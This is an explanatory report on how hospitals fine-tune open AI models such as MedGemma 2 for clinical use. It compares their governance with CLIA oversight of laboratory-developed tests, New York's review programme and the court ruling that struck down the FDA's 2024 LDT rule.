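# Governing locally fine-tuned AI models in hospitals and small institutions

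## What is a locally fine-tuned model, and why do hospitals build them?

A locally fine-tuned model is an AI model that an institution has retrained on its own data for its own use. In medicine, the institution is usually a hospital that takes a language model another organisation built and released, and retrains it on patient records. Although the hospital doesn't sell the model, it has made a new clinical tool, and its doctors may come to rely on it before anyone outside the hospital has examined it.

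Clinical laboratories have built their own diagnostic tests for decades. A test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses itself is called a laboratory-developed test (LDT). The US government certifies and inspects clinical laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) administers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices as products, and for years it also claimed authority over LDTs. Whether this arrangement would suit AI models depends first on what a hospital does to a model.

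### Open weights

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training sets the numbers. If a model is closed, its developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and a hospital can only send text in and get text back. The weights of an open-weight model are published, so anyone who accepts the licence can download, run and alter the model.

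A downloaded model also has frozen parameters, whereas a model behind an online service can change without warning, as Golden and Pilgrim (2025) point out in *MedGemma*, Google's announcement of an earlier set of open medical models. This matters to hospitals because testing a model is of little use if the vendor then replaces it.

### Ways to adapt a model, from shallow to deep

The shallowest method is prompting. The hospital writes standing instructions ("summarise this stay in one paragraph, list the medicines at discharge") and may add a few example answers for the model to imitate. The model's parameters do not change.

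Retrieval goes a step further by searching the hospital's own documents for passages relevant to the question and adding them to the prompt. The model can then answer from a patient's notes or a local guideline that was not in its training data. This may change the answers a lot, but it again leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Some models give a risk score rather than prose, and a hospital can change the score that triggers an alert. Suppose a model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 1 and the system alerts a nurse at 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 will catch more true cases but also cause more false alarms. This changes which patients get antibiotics, even though the model stays the same.

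Fine-tuning is where the training itself resumes. The hospital shows the model examples of the input and the output it wants, and an algorithm nudges the numbers until the model's output comes closer to the examples. Its most common cheap form is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, grids of numbers by which the model multiplies its internal representation of the text. Take one such matrix, *W*, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes *W* and learns a correction to it, which it builds by multiplying two thin matrices: *B*, with 4,096 rows and only *r* columns, and *A*, with *r* rows and 4,096 columns. The adapted layer then computes with

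*W* + *BA*

in place of *W*. If *r* is 8, *A* and *B* hold 65,536 numbers between them, 0.4% of what *W* holds. The bet behind the method is that a model which already reads and writes well needs only a simple correction to learn a narrow new task.

For any purpose that matters clinically, LoRA changes the model's parameters, because the model used in patient care computes with the sum of *W* and *BA*. This is true even if the hospital leaves the downloaded numbers untouched and keeps *A* and *B* in a small separate file, which it can remove at will. Engineers often add *BA* into *W* permanently and save the result as a new model. Prefix tuning, a related method, is harder to classify. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) describes it as adding trainable vectors to every layer while leaving the existing weights fixed.

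Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. It is the most flexible method but needs by far the most memory, because the computer must hold several working values for each parameter. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 400 gigabytes for a model with 25 billion parameters.

A new threshold can alter more treatment decisions than an adapter that makes a model write discharge letters in the house style, so regulation should not treat this list as a scale of risk. Google's *MedGemma* guide for developers likewise calls for the same level of validation after a change of prompt as after any other adaptation.

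### MedGemma 2

Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) describes it as the company's most advanced open model for health AI, and *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) gives details of its two sizes. The larger has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for any one token (a word or piece of a word). All 25.2 billion must still fit in memory, but the model does only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one, so it runs fast on modest equipment. Google intends it for a hospital's own servers or a private cloud. The smaller, E4B, is for phones, tablets and laptops, including clinic workstations with no connection. A compressed build of E4B takes 4 to 5 gigabytes, but Google has published no accuracy scores for it, so a clinic that wants to use it will have to test its accuracy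 itself.

The new model can write database queries to pull a patient's history and call outside tools to compute clinical scores. On MedAgentBench, a test of such tool use, the larger version scores 86.3%, compared with 81.3% for the general-purpose Gemma 4 model of the same size. This five-point gain from medical training is useful but modest, and it was measured before any hospital added its own records.

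Google offers all this as a foundation for developers, not as a finished clinical product. By Faisal's account, Google says clinicians need to oversee tools built on MedGemma 2 and verify their output. Golden and Pilgrim were blunter in their disclaimer for the 2025 models, stating that developers should not use them without validating and adapting them for the specific use, and that the outputs are not intended to directly inform diagnosis or treatment. Whoever adapts a model therefore has to determine whether it is fit for use with patients.

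### Running a model without retraining it

Many hospitals use AI models without fine-tuning them. The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels runs Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own server and has built it into Epic, its commercial patient-record system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how the system uses retrieval. For each question, the software gathers up to 20 of the patient's documents and adds them to the prompt until it reaches 50,000 characters. It can also fetch letters and imaging reports from other Brussels providers and search a chosen part of the medical literature.

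The pilot ran for a month with 28 physicians, of whom 18 used the assistant daily and 5 gave up after a first look. The hospital then opened it to all its physicians, nurses and students, and between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it in 14,910 conversations. These figures measure adoption, but Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time saved or patient outcomes. Pilot users rated fewer than 6% of the answers, so the true error rate is unknown. A quarter of the pilot conversations asked for possible diagnoses, although the physicians had mainly asked beforehand for better access to information. Saint-Luc notified the Belgian regulator of the system as an in-house medical device, regardless of whether the model had been retrained.

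### Hospitals that did retrain

The fullest account of a hospital that went further comes from Severance Hospital in Seoul. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project began in June 2024, put its first service into routine care that November, and cost less than $1.5 million in total. The model started as Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, which the Korean company Saltlux trained further on Korean text. The project team then trained Saltlux's version on about 90 gigabytes of medical text, working outside the hospital so that other institutions could reuse the result. The team did only the last step inside the hospital, tuning the model on 300 examples for each type of document. Each example paired extracts from patient records with the text that physicians wanted to see.

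The model drafts discharge summaries for the emergency department and background assessments before anaesthesia. Two physicians graded 100 drafts of each before launch. The discharge summaries scored 4.73 out of 5 for the correctness of their medical information. The anaesthesia drafts scored only 3.88, and in 33 of 200 ratings a physician judged that the draft would make decisions worse. Severance still put both into service, after disclosing the scores and showing its doctors examples of the errors. It did not need a device regulator's approval, because South Korea does not class documentation software as a medical device unless it involves medical judgement. The team had also left the anaesthetist's opinion and the patient's risk class out of the drafts, because it thought a model making such judgements could be risky.

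*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate, closer test of the discharge summaries and gives a larger training set of 592 emergency cases. Six physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then with the model's draft in front of them. Median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, and reviewers who did not know which notes were which preferred the assisted ones. Some of the speed may come from familiarity, since every physician had written up the same cases by hand about an hour earlier. An audit of errors found that six of the 50 drafts left something out, and one recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians deleted the invented treatment, but the least experienced one left it in.

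Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals around Chicago, is a borderline American example. Its engineers joined a small image model to OPT-125M, an open language model that is tiny by present standards, and trained the pair on the system's own data to draft X-ray reports, which is closer to building a model than to retraining a finished one. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,980 X-ray studies that radiologists read with the model's help in live care. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds, while a matched group of radiologists without the model showed no change. A blind peer review of 800 reports found no difference in accuracy. The radiologists were not assigned at random, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the study provides evidence from real patients,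 which most work on local models lacks.

Northwestern also tested the model as an alarm for unexpected collapsed lungs, without showing clinicians the alerts. It flagged 78 of 97,651 studies, and 56 of those showed a collapsed lung. It caught 24 of the 33 cases that met the criteria for an urgent alert.

### Why build locally?

Privacy is the reason hospitals give most often. Korean rules require medical records to stay on domestic servers, so Severance could not use foreign services such as ChatGPT. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, cite data protection as the reason for the self-hosted system at Magdeburg's university hospital in Germany. But local hosting does not by itself make data secure, according to *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, a 2026 account of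 a service at a hospital with 10,000 employees. The team there also needed a segmented network, firewall rules and constant monitoring of the isolation.

Cost is another reason to build local models, though a limited one. An outpatient visit at a large Korean hospital brings in less than $15 on average, according to Kim and colleagues, which leaves little to spend on a large model for each patient. Saint-Luc's server cost $400,000, which its own team considers too expensive for most hospitals, but smaller models can run on equipment that costs less than $50,000.

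Retraining improves performance on a narrow task from a model small enough to afford. Neither privacy nor hardware cost is strictly a reason to retrain, and Saint-Luc already has privacy with a model it hasn't retrained. In *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a fine-tuned model of 35 billion parameters named the right diagnosis in 87.9% of test cases, against 89.4% for GPT-5.1, a closed model that OpenAI has since replaced. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* compared methods on German-language records from a Swiss hospital and found that a fine-tuned model beat larger ones that had only received prompts. That study used past records, and the physicians who graded the notes often disagreed, so it is better evidence that fine-tuning helps than of how much it helps.

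Language was a strong reason to fine-tune in Seoul, where doctors mix Korean and English within a single note, but it is probably becoming a weaker one. Saint-Luc's clinicians work largely in French, and an untuned Qwen3 served them well enough, apart from one complaint about an answer in Spanish. Local practice may remain a reason for longer. Severance's emergency physicians wanted one dense paragraph, and Northwestern's model receives the radiologist's name along with the image, presumably so that the draft can follow that person's habits. A general model cannot learn these preferences from public text, although a good prompt may convey some of them.

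A specialist centre may hold more records of a rare disease than any public collection, which is a possible reason to fine-tune a model there. None of the deployed systems above was built for this purpose. It is difficult because a hospital with forty such patients has few to train the model on and even fewer to test it with.

### An invented hospital

Severance has 2,400 beds and a medical school, and Northwestern has its own engineers. A hypothetical smaller hospital has 150 beds and a small IT department. It downloads an open model with 26 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on its own records to draft discharge summaries and flag possible sepsis. A physician edits and signs each summary. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can cause organ failure within hours.

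The two jobs fail in different ways, though the hospital may think of them as one project, with one model on one server. A physician who knows the patient has to sign each draft and can correct a bad one, although a junior physician may miss the error, as in Seoul. When the model fails to flag a patient with sepsis, nothing appears on any screen for anyone to correct.

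## How does CLIA oversee tests that a laboratory develops itself?

A wrong laboratory result can go as unnoticed as a missed sepsis alert. A doctor who reads a potassium level of 4.1 cannot tell from the number that the true value is 6.1. CLIA addresses this problem by regulating the laboratory. The government checks the laboratory's premises, staff and routines, then largely trusts it to vet its own tests, including those it developed itself.

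### Certificates and complexity

The rules are in Part 493 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published in the eCFR as *Laboratory Requirements*. Any facility that examines material from the human body to diagnose, prevent or treat disease needs a certificate, unless a state with equally strict rules licenses it. Research laboratories that report no results for individual patients are exempt. The application lists the laboratory's tests, its methods and the qualifications of its staff. A new laboratory then gets a registration certificate, which lets it test patients before its first inspection. Once it passes inspection, it gets a full certificate, valid for at most two years.

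CLIA's requirements depend on how hard a test is to run. Waived tests, such as urine dipsticks and pregnancy tests, are so simple that a mistake is unlikely or harmless. A laboratory that runs only waived tests mainly has to follow the manufacturers' instructions. Officials score every other test from 1 to 3 on each of seven criteria, including the training it takes, the stability of its chemicals and the judgement needed to interpret it. Tests with a total of 12 or less are moderate complexity, and those above 12 are high complexity.

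A laboratory-developed test (LDT) is not normally scored for complexity. The rules treat any test that is not on the published lists as high complexity until someone asks for a review. This puts LDTs in the strictest category, but NIH's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for Laboratory Developed Tests* points out that complexity is not the same as risk. An in-house vitamin test and an in-house test used to decide whether a patient gets chemotherapy are both high complexity, and must meet much the same CLIA requirements.

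### The laboratory director

Every laboratory that runs high-complexity tests must have a qualified director, usually a physician or a scientist with a doctorate and laboratory training. The director must approve, sign and date each written procedure, and each change to one, before staff use it. Under CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), the handbook for its inspectors, the director also chooses the quality control materials. The director decides with a clinical consultant whether a new test performs well enough for the doctors who will order it.

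Laboratory directors are personally responsible under CLIA. If the government revokes a laboratory's certificate, the statute bars anyone who operated it from owning or operating another for two years, and the regulations count a director who runs the laboratory as an operator. From January 2027, New York will also require current board certification for most directors who are scientists rather than physicians. McGuireWoods' *New York Overhauls Clinical Laboratory Director Qualifications* (2026) gives an estimate that 85 of 665 laboratories will have to replace or restructure their leadership.

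### Daily controls

On each day that a laboratory measures the amount of a substance in patients' samples, it must also measure two control materials with different known concentrations. For a yes-or-no test, it must run one positive and one negative control. Staff must handle the controls the same way they handle patients' samples, and they may not report any patient's result until the controls are within the laboratory's limits. The eCFR's *Analytic Systems* also requires laboratories to check the instrument's calibration at least every six months and after events such as a complete change of reagents.

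CMS does not accept an instrument's electronic self-test as a control, because the self-test covers only part of the testing process. For many kinds of test, CMS lets laboratories run controls less often if they write a risk assessment and support it with data from their own premises, not only the manufacturer's data.

### Proficiency testing

In proficiency testing, an outside organisation approved by CMS sends the laboratory samples without disclosing what is in them, so staff don't know the expected results as they do with controls. The laboratory tests the samples the way it tests patients' samples and returns its results. The organisation then grades them, often against the average of all participants after dropping outliers. It is a violation to treat the samples with special care or to send one to another laboratory for a second opinion before the deadline.

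Wadsworth Center's *CLEP PT Guide 2026* (2025) sets the rules for laboratories with a New York permit. It requires five samples per substance, three times a year for most substances. Under the federal rules, a laboratory that fails on the same substance in two consecutive testing events, or in two out of three, has participated unsuccessfully and risks sanctions.

Federal proficiency testing covers only the substances on a fixed list. A new in-house test often measures something that is not on the list, and if no other laboratory runs the test, there are no peers to compare results with. For tests of unlisted substances, CLIA requires the laboratory to check accuracy itself at least twice a year, for instance by exchanging samples with a colleague elsewhere. The most novel tests therefore get the least outside checking, although they would probably benefit most from it.

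### Inspection every two years

Inspectors come about every two years. They may work for CMS, a state agency acting on its behalf, or a CMS-approved private accreditor that the laboratory chooses, such as the College of American Pathologists (CAP). They can interview staff, watch them work, copy records and ask them to run samples. According to the NIH guide, they also look at the documents supporting tests that the laboratory has developed since the last visit. A laboratory could therefore use a new test for almost two years before anyone from outside reads the evidence for it. It must report a change of method, but it has up to six months after the change to do so.

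CMS checks the accreditors by reinspecting a sample of the laboratories they accredit. In the regulations' example of how to score an accreditor, CMS finds serious faults at 60 of 200 laboratories. The accreditor had reported comparable faults at 22 of the 60 and apparently missed the other 38, so its "rate of disparity" is 38 out of 200, or 19%. A laboratory with serious faults can lose its certificate and its Medicare payments, and few hospital laboratories could survive either loss.

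### Verifying a test or establishing its performance

Most of these duties apply both to tests a laboratory buys and to tests it develops itself. The main difference is in 42 CFR 493.1253, which sets out what a laboratory must do before it reports the first result from a new test.

A laboratory that uses an unmodified test cleared or approved by the FDA has to *verify* it. The laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's stated accuracy, precision and range, and check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. This is enough because the manufacturer has already studied the test.

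A laboratory that modifies a cleared test or develops its own must *establish* the test's performance by producing its own figures, because it has no adequate published ones to match. The regulation lists six characteristics to establish (accuracy, precision, analytical sensitivity, analytical specificity, reportable range and reference intervals), plus any other the test needs.

CMS treats any change that could affect a test's performance as a modification, including a different incubation time, a skipped step or a new cut-off between positive and negative. Lowering a sepsis model's alert threshold would be the same kind of change. Using a test for a new purpose also counts, such as screening healthy people with a test made to diagnose sick ones. A moderate-complexity test becomes high complexity once it is modified, so a small laboratory that meets only the moderate standard may not make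 even a minor change.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Understanding the Role of Lab Developed Tests in Vitro Diagnostics* (2021) reports on a survey in which some experienced laboratory managers did not realise that changing how they handled specimens for an FDA-reviewed test had turned it into an LDT. Some laboratories are therefore probably running modified tests that they have only verified.

### An illustrative validation

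Suppose a laboratory develops its own blood test for vitamin D using a mass spectrometer, an instrument that tells molecules apart by their mass. The results below are invented, and concentrations are in nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL).

| Characteristic | What the laboratory does | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Splits 40 patients' samples with a laboratory whose method is known to be accurate | Its results are 2% higher on average |
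| Precision | Measures two control samples five times a day for five days | Results vary by about 6% at 15 ng/mL and 4% at 60 ng/mL |
| Analytical sensitivity | Dilutes samples until the instrument cannot tell them from a blank | The lowest measurable level is 4 ng/mL |
| Analytical specificity | Adds blood fats, haemoglobin and molecules similar to vitamin D | One similar molecule registers as vitamin D |
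| Reportable range | Measures samples of known concentration, from very low to very high | Results are reliable from 4 to 150 ng/mL |
| Reference interval | Tests 120 healthy adults from the area | The middle 95% fall between 13 and 56 ng/mL |

Five of these results look fine, but the specificity result should stop the launch. The body makes a molecule very similar to vitamin D, with exactly the same mass, and infants can have a lot of it in their blood. If a baby has 12 ng/mL of vitamin D and 10 ng/mL of the similar molecule, the instrument reads 22, and the doctor may miss a deficiency. The laboratory lengthens the step that separates the molecules before they reach the instrument, and the same sample now reads 12.4. Because the method has changed, the laboratory repeats the other studies. It then writes up the results, and the director signs the procedure.

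The regulation doesn't specify how many samples a laboratory must test or how much error is acceptable. The director and the clinical consultant decide both, and the inspector later checks that the laboratory did the work and recorded it. A careful director may well require more than a regulator would, but a laboratory can also meet weak requirements set by a careless one.

### What CLIA does not require

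This file would show that the laboratory measures vitamin D well, which is called analytical validity. It would not show whether a patient with a level of 16 ng/mL is at risk of brittle bones or would benefit from supplements. Those are questions of clinical validity, which CLIA does not require a laboratory to establish. The omission does little harm for vitamin D, because other researchers have studied these questions for decades. It is more serious if a laboratory invents a score from a dozen proteins and offers it as a sign of early cancer, because that laboratory may be the only one with any evidence of what the score means.

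AACC's *Modernization of CLIA* (2021), a position statement from an association of laboratory professionals, acknowledges that CLIA does not cover clinical validity but notes that the major private accreditors do. The NIH guide names CAP and the Joint Commission, which also accredits hospitals. How much a laboratory must prove therefore depends partly on which inspector it chose.

CLIA does not require anyone outside the laboratory to review a laboratory-developed test (LDT) before its first use. The FDA tried to add such a review in 2024, but a court struck down its rule. MLO's *Build, buy, or borrow risk*, a 2026 trade magazine article, warns laboratories that they must still meet all of CLIA's validation requirements. There is also no comprehensive national list of LDTs. Pew found that insurance claims and health records do not distinguish them from FDA-reviewed tests, so nobody knows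 exactly how often laboratories use them or for what.

Software fits awkwardly into CLIA because the regulations define a test system as the instructions, instruments, chemicals and other supplies needed to produce a test result, without mentioning algorithms. A working group of CLIAC, the government's advisory committee on CLIA, proposed adding algorithms to the definition, according to the committee's *CLIA Regulations Assessment Workgroup Meeting Summary Report* (2022). The group thought CLIA could accommodate a model that a laboratory trains, validates and then leaves unchanged, but not one that keeps retraining itself on new data, unless the laboratory was willing to revalidate it continuously. The group also wanted proficiency testing for algorithms that laboratories develop themselves.

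### New York reviews tests beforehand

New York and Washington State run their own laboratory programmes, which the federal government accepts in place of CLIA, as Westgard QC's *The New Method Validation Regulations* notes. New York's programme requires much more than CLIA does. Any US laboratory that tests specimens collected in New York needs a state permit, and it needs state approval for each in-house test it uses on them unless the FDA has already cleared or approved the test. Scientists at the Wadsworth Center, the state health department's laboratory, review both analytical and clinical validity. In its submission checklist, Wadsworth Center (2026) asks for the clinical reasons for ordering the test and, where appropriate, how common the condition is.

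Since 2016 New York has sorted these tests by risk. Under the Wadsworth Center's *Tiered Evaluation of Laboratory Developed Tests Policy* (2023), the laboratory fills in a form about the test and usually learns its risk category within three to six weeks. Reviewers consider how much a treatment decision depends on the result, how badly a wrong result could hurt the patient, and whether the method is well established *in that laboratory*. A high-risk test must wait for full approval, and the state promises no date. A moderate-risk test gets conditional approval, so the laboratory can start using it while the review is pending. The state approves low-risk tests without a full review.

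New York's risk ranking depends heavily on the laboratory's record. A test that could lead to serious harm if it is wrong ranks as high risk when the method is new to the laboratory, but only as moderate risk when the laboratory has a good history with an accepted method. The state may postpone the review of some moderate-risk tests indefinitely. Even New York therefore lets some consequential tests reach patients before its scientists have finished examining them, presumably because it has too few reviewers to examine them all first.

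According to Wadsworth Center's *Frequently Asked Questions about LDTs*, a laboratory that changes an approved test's procedure or intended use generally has to submit the test again. The state charges no separate fee for a review because permit holders already pay for the programme through their general fees. It has requirements for tests that incorporate AI, but it reviews software only as part of a particular laboratory test.

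## Why did the FDA try to regulate laboratory-developed tests, and why did it fail?

From the early 1990s, the FDA maintained that laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) were medical devices and that it could require laboratories to submit them for review before using them on patients, as New York does. For most of that time, it chose not to require review. In 2024 it issued a rule to start requiring it, but in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule, holding that an LDT is not a device.

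### A law written for products

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA broad control over devices. The statute's definition of a device lists instruments, machines, implants and "in vitro reagents" (chemicals for testing samples outside the body), and ends with any "other similar or related article" intended for diagnosing or treating disease. Manufacturers must register with the FDA, follow its quality rules, report injuries, and get its permission before selling riskier devices. The definition doesn't mention tests that a laboratory makes for itself.

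The FDA read the law as covering laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) but did not enforce it against most of them, a policy called enforcement discretion. It explained why in *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the final rule that was meant to end the policy. In 1976, hospital laboratories mostly made LDTs by hand, in small numbers, for local patients or for rare diseases. They used ingredients that were already legal for clinical use, and the doctors who interpreted the results worked in the same institution and knew the patient.

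By the 2020s a company could run one large laboratory, advertise a test across the country and receive samples by post from every state. Its software might turn dozens of measurements into a score used to decide whether a patient got chemotherapy. If the company developed the test in that laboratory, it was an LDT, just like a hospital's in-house vitamin assay, and the FDA left it alone.

The agency tried several times to narrow the policy. In 2006 it published draft guidance on tests that use an algorithm to combine several measurements into one result, but it never finalised the draft. In October 2014 it proposed to bring nearly all LDTs under device law over about nine years, starting with the riskiest. Laboratories objected to the plan and argued that so large a change needed a formal rule rather than guidance, which only describes how an agency intends to act. The FDA shelved the draft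 after the presidential election of November 2016.

In August 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, announced that the FDA could not require advance review of LDTs without a formal rule. The next administration withdrew that policy in November 2021.

### The VALID Act

In 2022, Congress came close to settling the question with the VALID Act, which would have created a new legal category for diagnostic tests, separate from devices, covering both LDTs and manufacturers' test kits. High-risk tests would have needed individual review. For moderate-risk tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests*, the FDA would have certified a developer's technology, and the certificate would have covered similar tests from the same developer. For instance, a laboratory that had shown it could design sound tests for inherited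 heart conditions might have added another gene without a new application.

The VALID Act was probably the best compromise anyone offered, because it spared competent laboratories from repeating paperwork. The Senate health committee put the act into a bill renewing the fees that companies pay the FDA. Academic medical centres lobbied against the act, and Congress renewed the fees without it in September 2022. Congress also left it out of the year-end spending law, and the FDA fell back on the authority it believed it had held since 1976.

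### The 2024 rule

The FDA proposed its rule in October 2023, received more than 6,500 comments and published the final version on 6 May 2024. The existing regulation stated that diagnostic products are devices, and the FDA added ten words: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The practical consequences came from an accompanying policy to phase out the agency's enforcement discretion over four years.

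| Starting date | What the FDA would have expected of laboratories |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Report injuries and malfunctions, report corrections and withdrawals of tests, and keep complaint files |
| May 2026 | Register, list their tests, and follow the rules on labelling and on studies of experimental tests |
| May 2027 | Meet the remaining quality rules, including documented control of a test's design |
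| November 2027 | Submit high-risk tests for review |
| May 2028 | Submit moderate-risk tests for review, along with any low-risk tests that need it |

The final rule was milder than the proposal. The FDA would not generally have required advance review of tests already in use when it issued the rule, unless the laboratory changed them significantly. It made a similar concession for tests that a health system's laboratory developed for that system's patients, if no authorised test met their needs. Tests that New York had approved would not also have needed FDA review, and the agency fully exempted tests within the veterans' and military health systems.

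These concessions had two weaknesses. They were a matter of enforcement discretion, so the FDA could revise them later without changing the regulation. Most tests in use in 2024 could also have remained in use without the FDA reviewing them first, including any of the faulty ones it cited as its reason for acting.

### How good was the evidence of faulty tests?

New York State told the FDA that more than half of laboratories' original applications could not be approved as submitted, because of design flaws, inadequate validation data or process problems that cast doubt on the results. Some of these tests may have been sound despite a poor application. But New York's scientists based their judgment on a review of the files, and most other states require no such review.

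The FDA also cited a comparison in which 19 laboratories used their own tests to look for cancer mutations in prepared samples. Only seven reported every mutation correctly, and the in-house tests were less accurate overall than the equivalent FDA-authorised test. Critics reanalysed the data and found that eight laboratories had reported every mutation correctly.

The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), a professional body that sued the FDA over the rule, cites a study with better results. Annette Kim and colleagues compared proficiency-testing results for three common cancer genes in *JAMA Oncology* in 2018, and laboratories' own tests and FDA-approved tests both scored above 97%. The two findings are compatible because laboratories can be very good at familiar mutations, which they see in every round of proficiency testing, and much less reliable on a full set that includes hard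 ones.

Both supporters and opponents of FDA oversight could cite the pandemic. The FDA's enforcement discretion had never covered tests for declared emergencies, so in February 2020 university laboratories needed its authorisation for their coronavirus tests. The government's own test was faulty, and the country lost weeks of testing before the FDA relaxed the requirement at the end of the month. But the FDA later reported that 82 of the first 125 laboratories to request authorisation had problems with their test's design or validation.

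The FDA's best argument may be a less dramatic episode involving biotin. Many blood tests use this vitamin to bind their chemicals together, and people who take high-dose biotin supplements can get false results. The FDA noticed the problem by comparing reports from several manufacturers, which then redesigned their tests. It could not tell which LDTs had the same fault because laboratories did not have to list their tests or report errors. A single laboratory might never see enough cases to notice the problem. The episode is a strong argument for requiring a register and error reports, which are among the cheaper duties in the rule, but it has little bearing on whether the FDA needed to review every new test in advance.

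### The FDA's estimate of costs and benefits

The FDA estimated that the rule would affect nearly 1,200 laboratories and about 80,000 existing tests. It projected costs of $1.29 billion and benefits of $3.51 billion a year, averaged over 20 years, with most of the benefits coming from fewer patients being harmed by wrong diagnoses. Both figures use a 7% discount rate, which gives less weight to later costs and benefits.

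The central estimate favours the rule, but the ranges around these figures are too wide to settle the argument. Costs ran from $566 million to $3.56 billion a year and benefits from $990 million to $11.1 billion, so costs could have exceeded benefits. Benefits were harder to estimate because there was no list of LDTs and there were no reports of the patients they had harmed.

The cost averaged more than $1 million a year per laboratory, though that figure includes the FDA's own expenses, and a national company would have paid far more than a small hospital.

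### What hospitals and laboratories feared

Hospitals and laboratories argued that patients would lose access to tests under the rule, especially tests for rare diseases. In the 2024 financial year, the FDA's standard fee for reviewing a high-risk device was $483,560. For a children's hospital that runs a test on 50 patients a year, that fee would add $967 to each result over ten years, before the cost of any studies. Many hospitals would have stopped offering the test. The standard fee for a moderate-risk test was $21,760, or about $44 a result in the same example, which a hospital could more easily absorb.

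The exemption for unmet needs addressed part of this objection. It covered a hospital system that tested its own patients, but not a specialist laboratory that received samples from dozens of unrelated hospitals. Rare-disease testing often depends on such laboratories because no single hospital has enough patients. A small hospital without a specialist laboratory would have relied on an outside one that the exemption did not cover.

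Laboratories also change their tests often, to add a newly discovered mutation or replace a chemical a supplier has discontinued. Under the rule, a significant change to an older test would have ended its exemption from review. A laboratory might then have kept an outdated version because improving it would have been too expensive. This seems a more serious problem than the fees, since it would have discouraged the kind of correction the FDA wanted.

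The professional bodies argued that CLIA, private accreditation and proficiency testing already provided enough oversight. The FDA replied that CLIA was no substitute for its own oversight, and noted that CMS had said the same. The FDA was right about clinical validity, which CLIA does not cover. The predictions that laboratories would withdraw tests were plausible, but nobody can check them because the court vacated the rule five weeks before its first requirements were due to take effect.

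### The ruling of 31 March 2025

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, a trade group, and the testing company HealthTrackRx sued about three weeks after the rule appeared. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) argued that the FDA had exceeded its authority and acted arbitrarily. The Association for Molecular Pathology sued separately, and Judge Sean Jordan of the Eastern District of Texas decided both cases together on the question of authority.

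The timing helped the laboratories. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means, rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading of it. Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025) describes the Texas case as among the first challenges to an FDA rule that a court decided after *Loper Bright*.

Judge Jordan began with the definition of a device, which includes instruments, machines, implants and reagents. Because these are all physical things, he read "article" at the end of the list as meaning a physical thing too. An LDT, in his view, is a procedure in which trained people examine a sample with various tools, apply their judgement and send the doctor a report. He concluded that this is a professional service, like much of medicine.

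The FDA had argued that the reagents and instruments in a test form a system, and that the system is a device. Jordan accepted that each part may be a device, but he did not accept that using them makes the laboratory's work a device. A surgeon uses scalpels, clamps and monitors, all of which the FDA regulates, but the operation is not a device. Jordan thought the FDA's reading had no clear limit that would keep it from covering medical practice in general.

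Other parts of the statute, which deal with commercial distribution, shipment between states and the labels that accompany a product, supported the same conclusion. A laboratory that runs its own test ships no product and gives its customer only information.

CLIA was the other main support for the ruling. In 1988 Congress wrote a detailed law about laboratory testing and gave the job to the agency now called CMS. Jordan found it hard to believe that Congress would have done this if it thought the FDA had already been in charge of the same tests for 12 years. The FDA had not openly claimed the power until 1992, and Congress had since considered bills such as the VALID Act without passing them. Under *Loper Bright*, courts give more weight to an agency's reading of a law if the agency adopted it early and held to it consistently. The FDA had done neither, and its decades of restraint, which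 were meant to spare laboratories, counted against it.

The argument from CLIA is stronger than the argument from the word "article". If a manufacturer sells the chemicals for a vitamin D test in a box with instructions, the box is a device. If a laboratory prepares the same chemicals and follows the same steps, the patient faces the same risk from a wrong result, but on Jordan's reading there is no device for the FDA to review. His distinction fits the statute's focus on products and is easy to apply, but it has little to do with how dangerous a test is.

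The ruling left the FDA its authority over physical products, including the reagents, instruments and complete test kits that manufacturers sell to laboratories, so the agency can still influence LDTs through these products. Jordan did not have to decide whether the same reasoning protects software that a hospital makes for itself. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a commentary for the Food and Drug Law Institute, expects the ruling to have sweeping implications for laboratories and the doctors and patients who depend on them.

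### No appeal, and a formal end

The government did not appeal within the 60 days allowed, so no appeals court has ruled on whether an LDT is a device. A judge elsewhere could disagree with Jordan, but only in a new case, which the FDA would have to start by acting against a laboratory.

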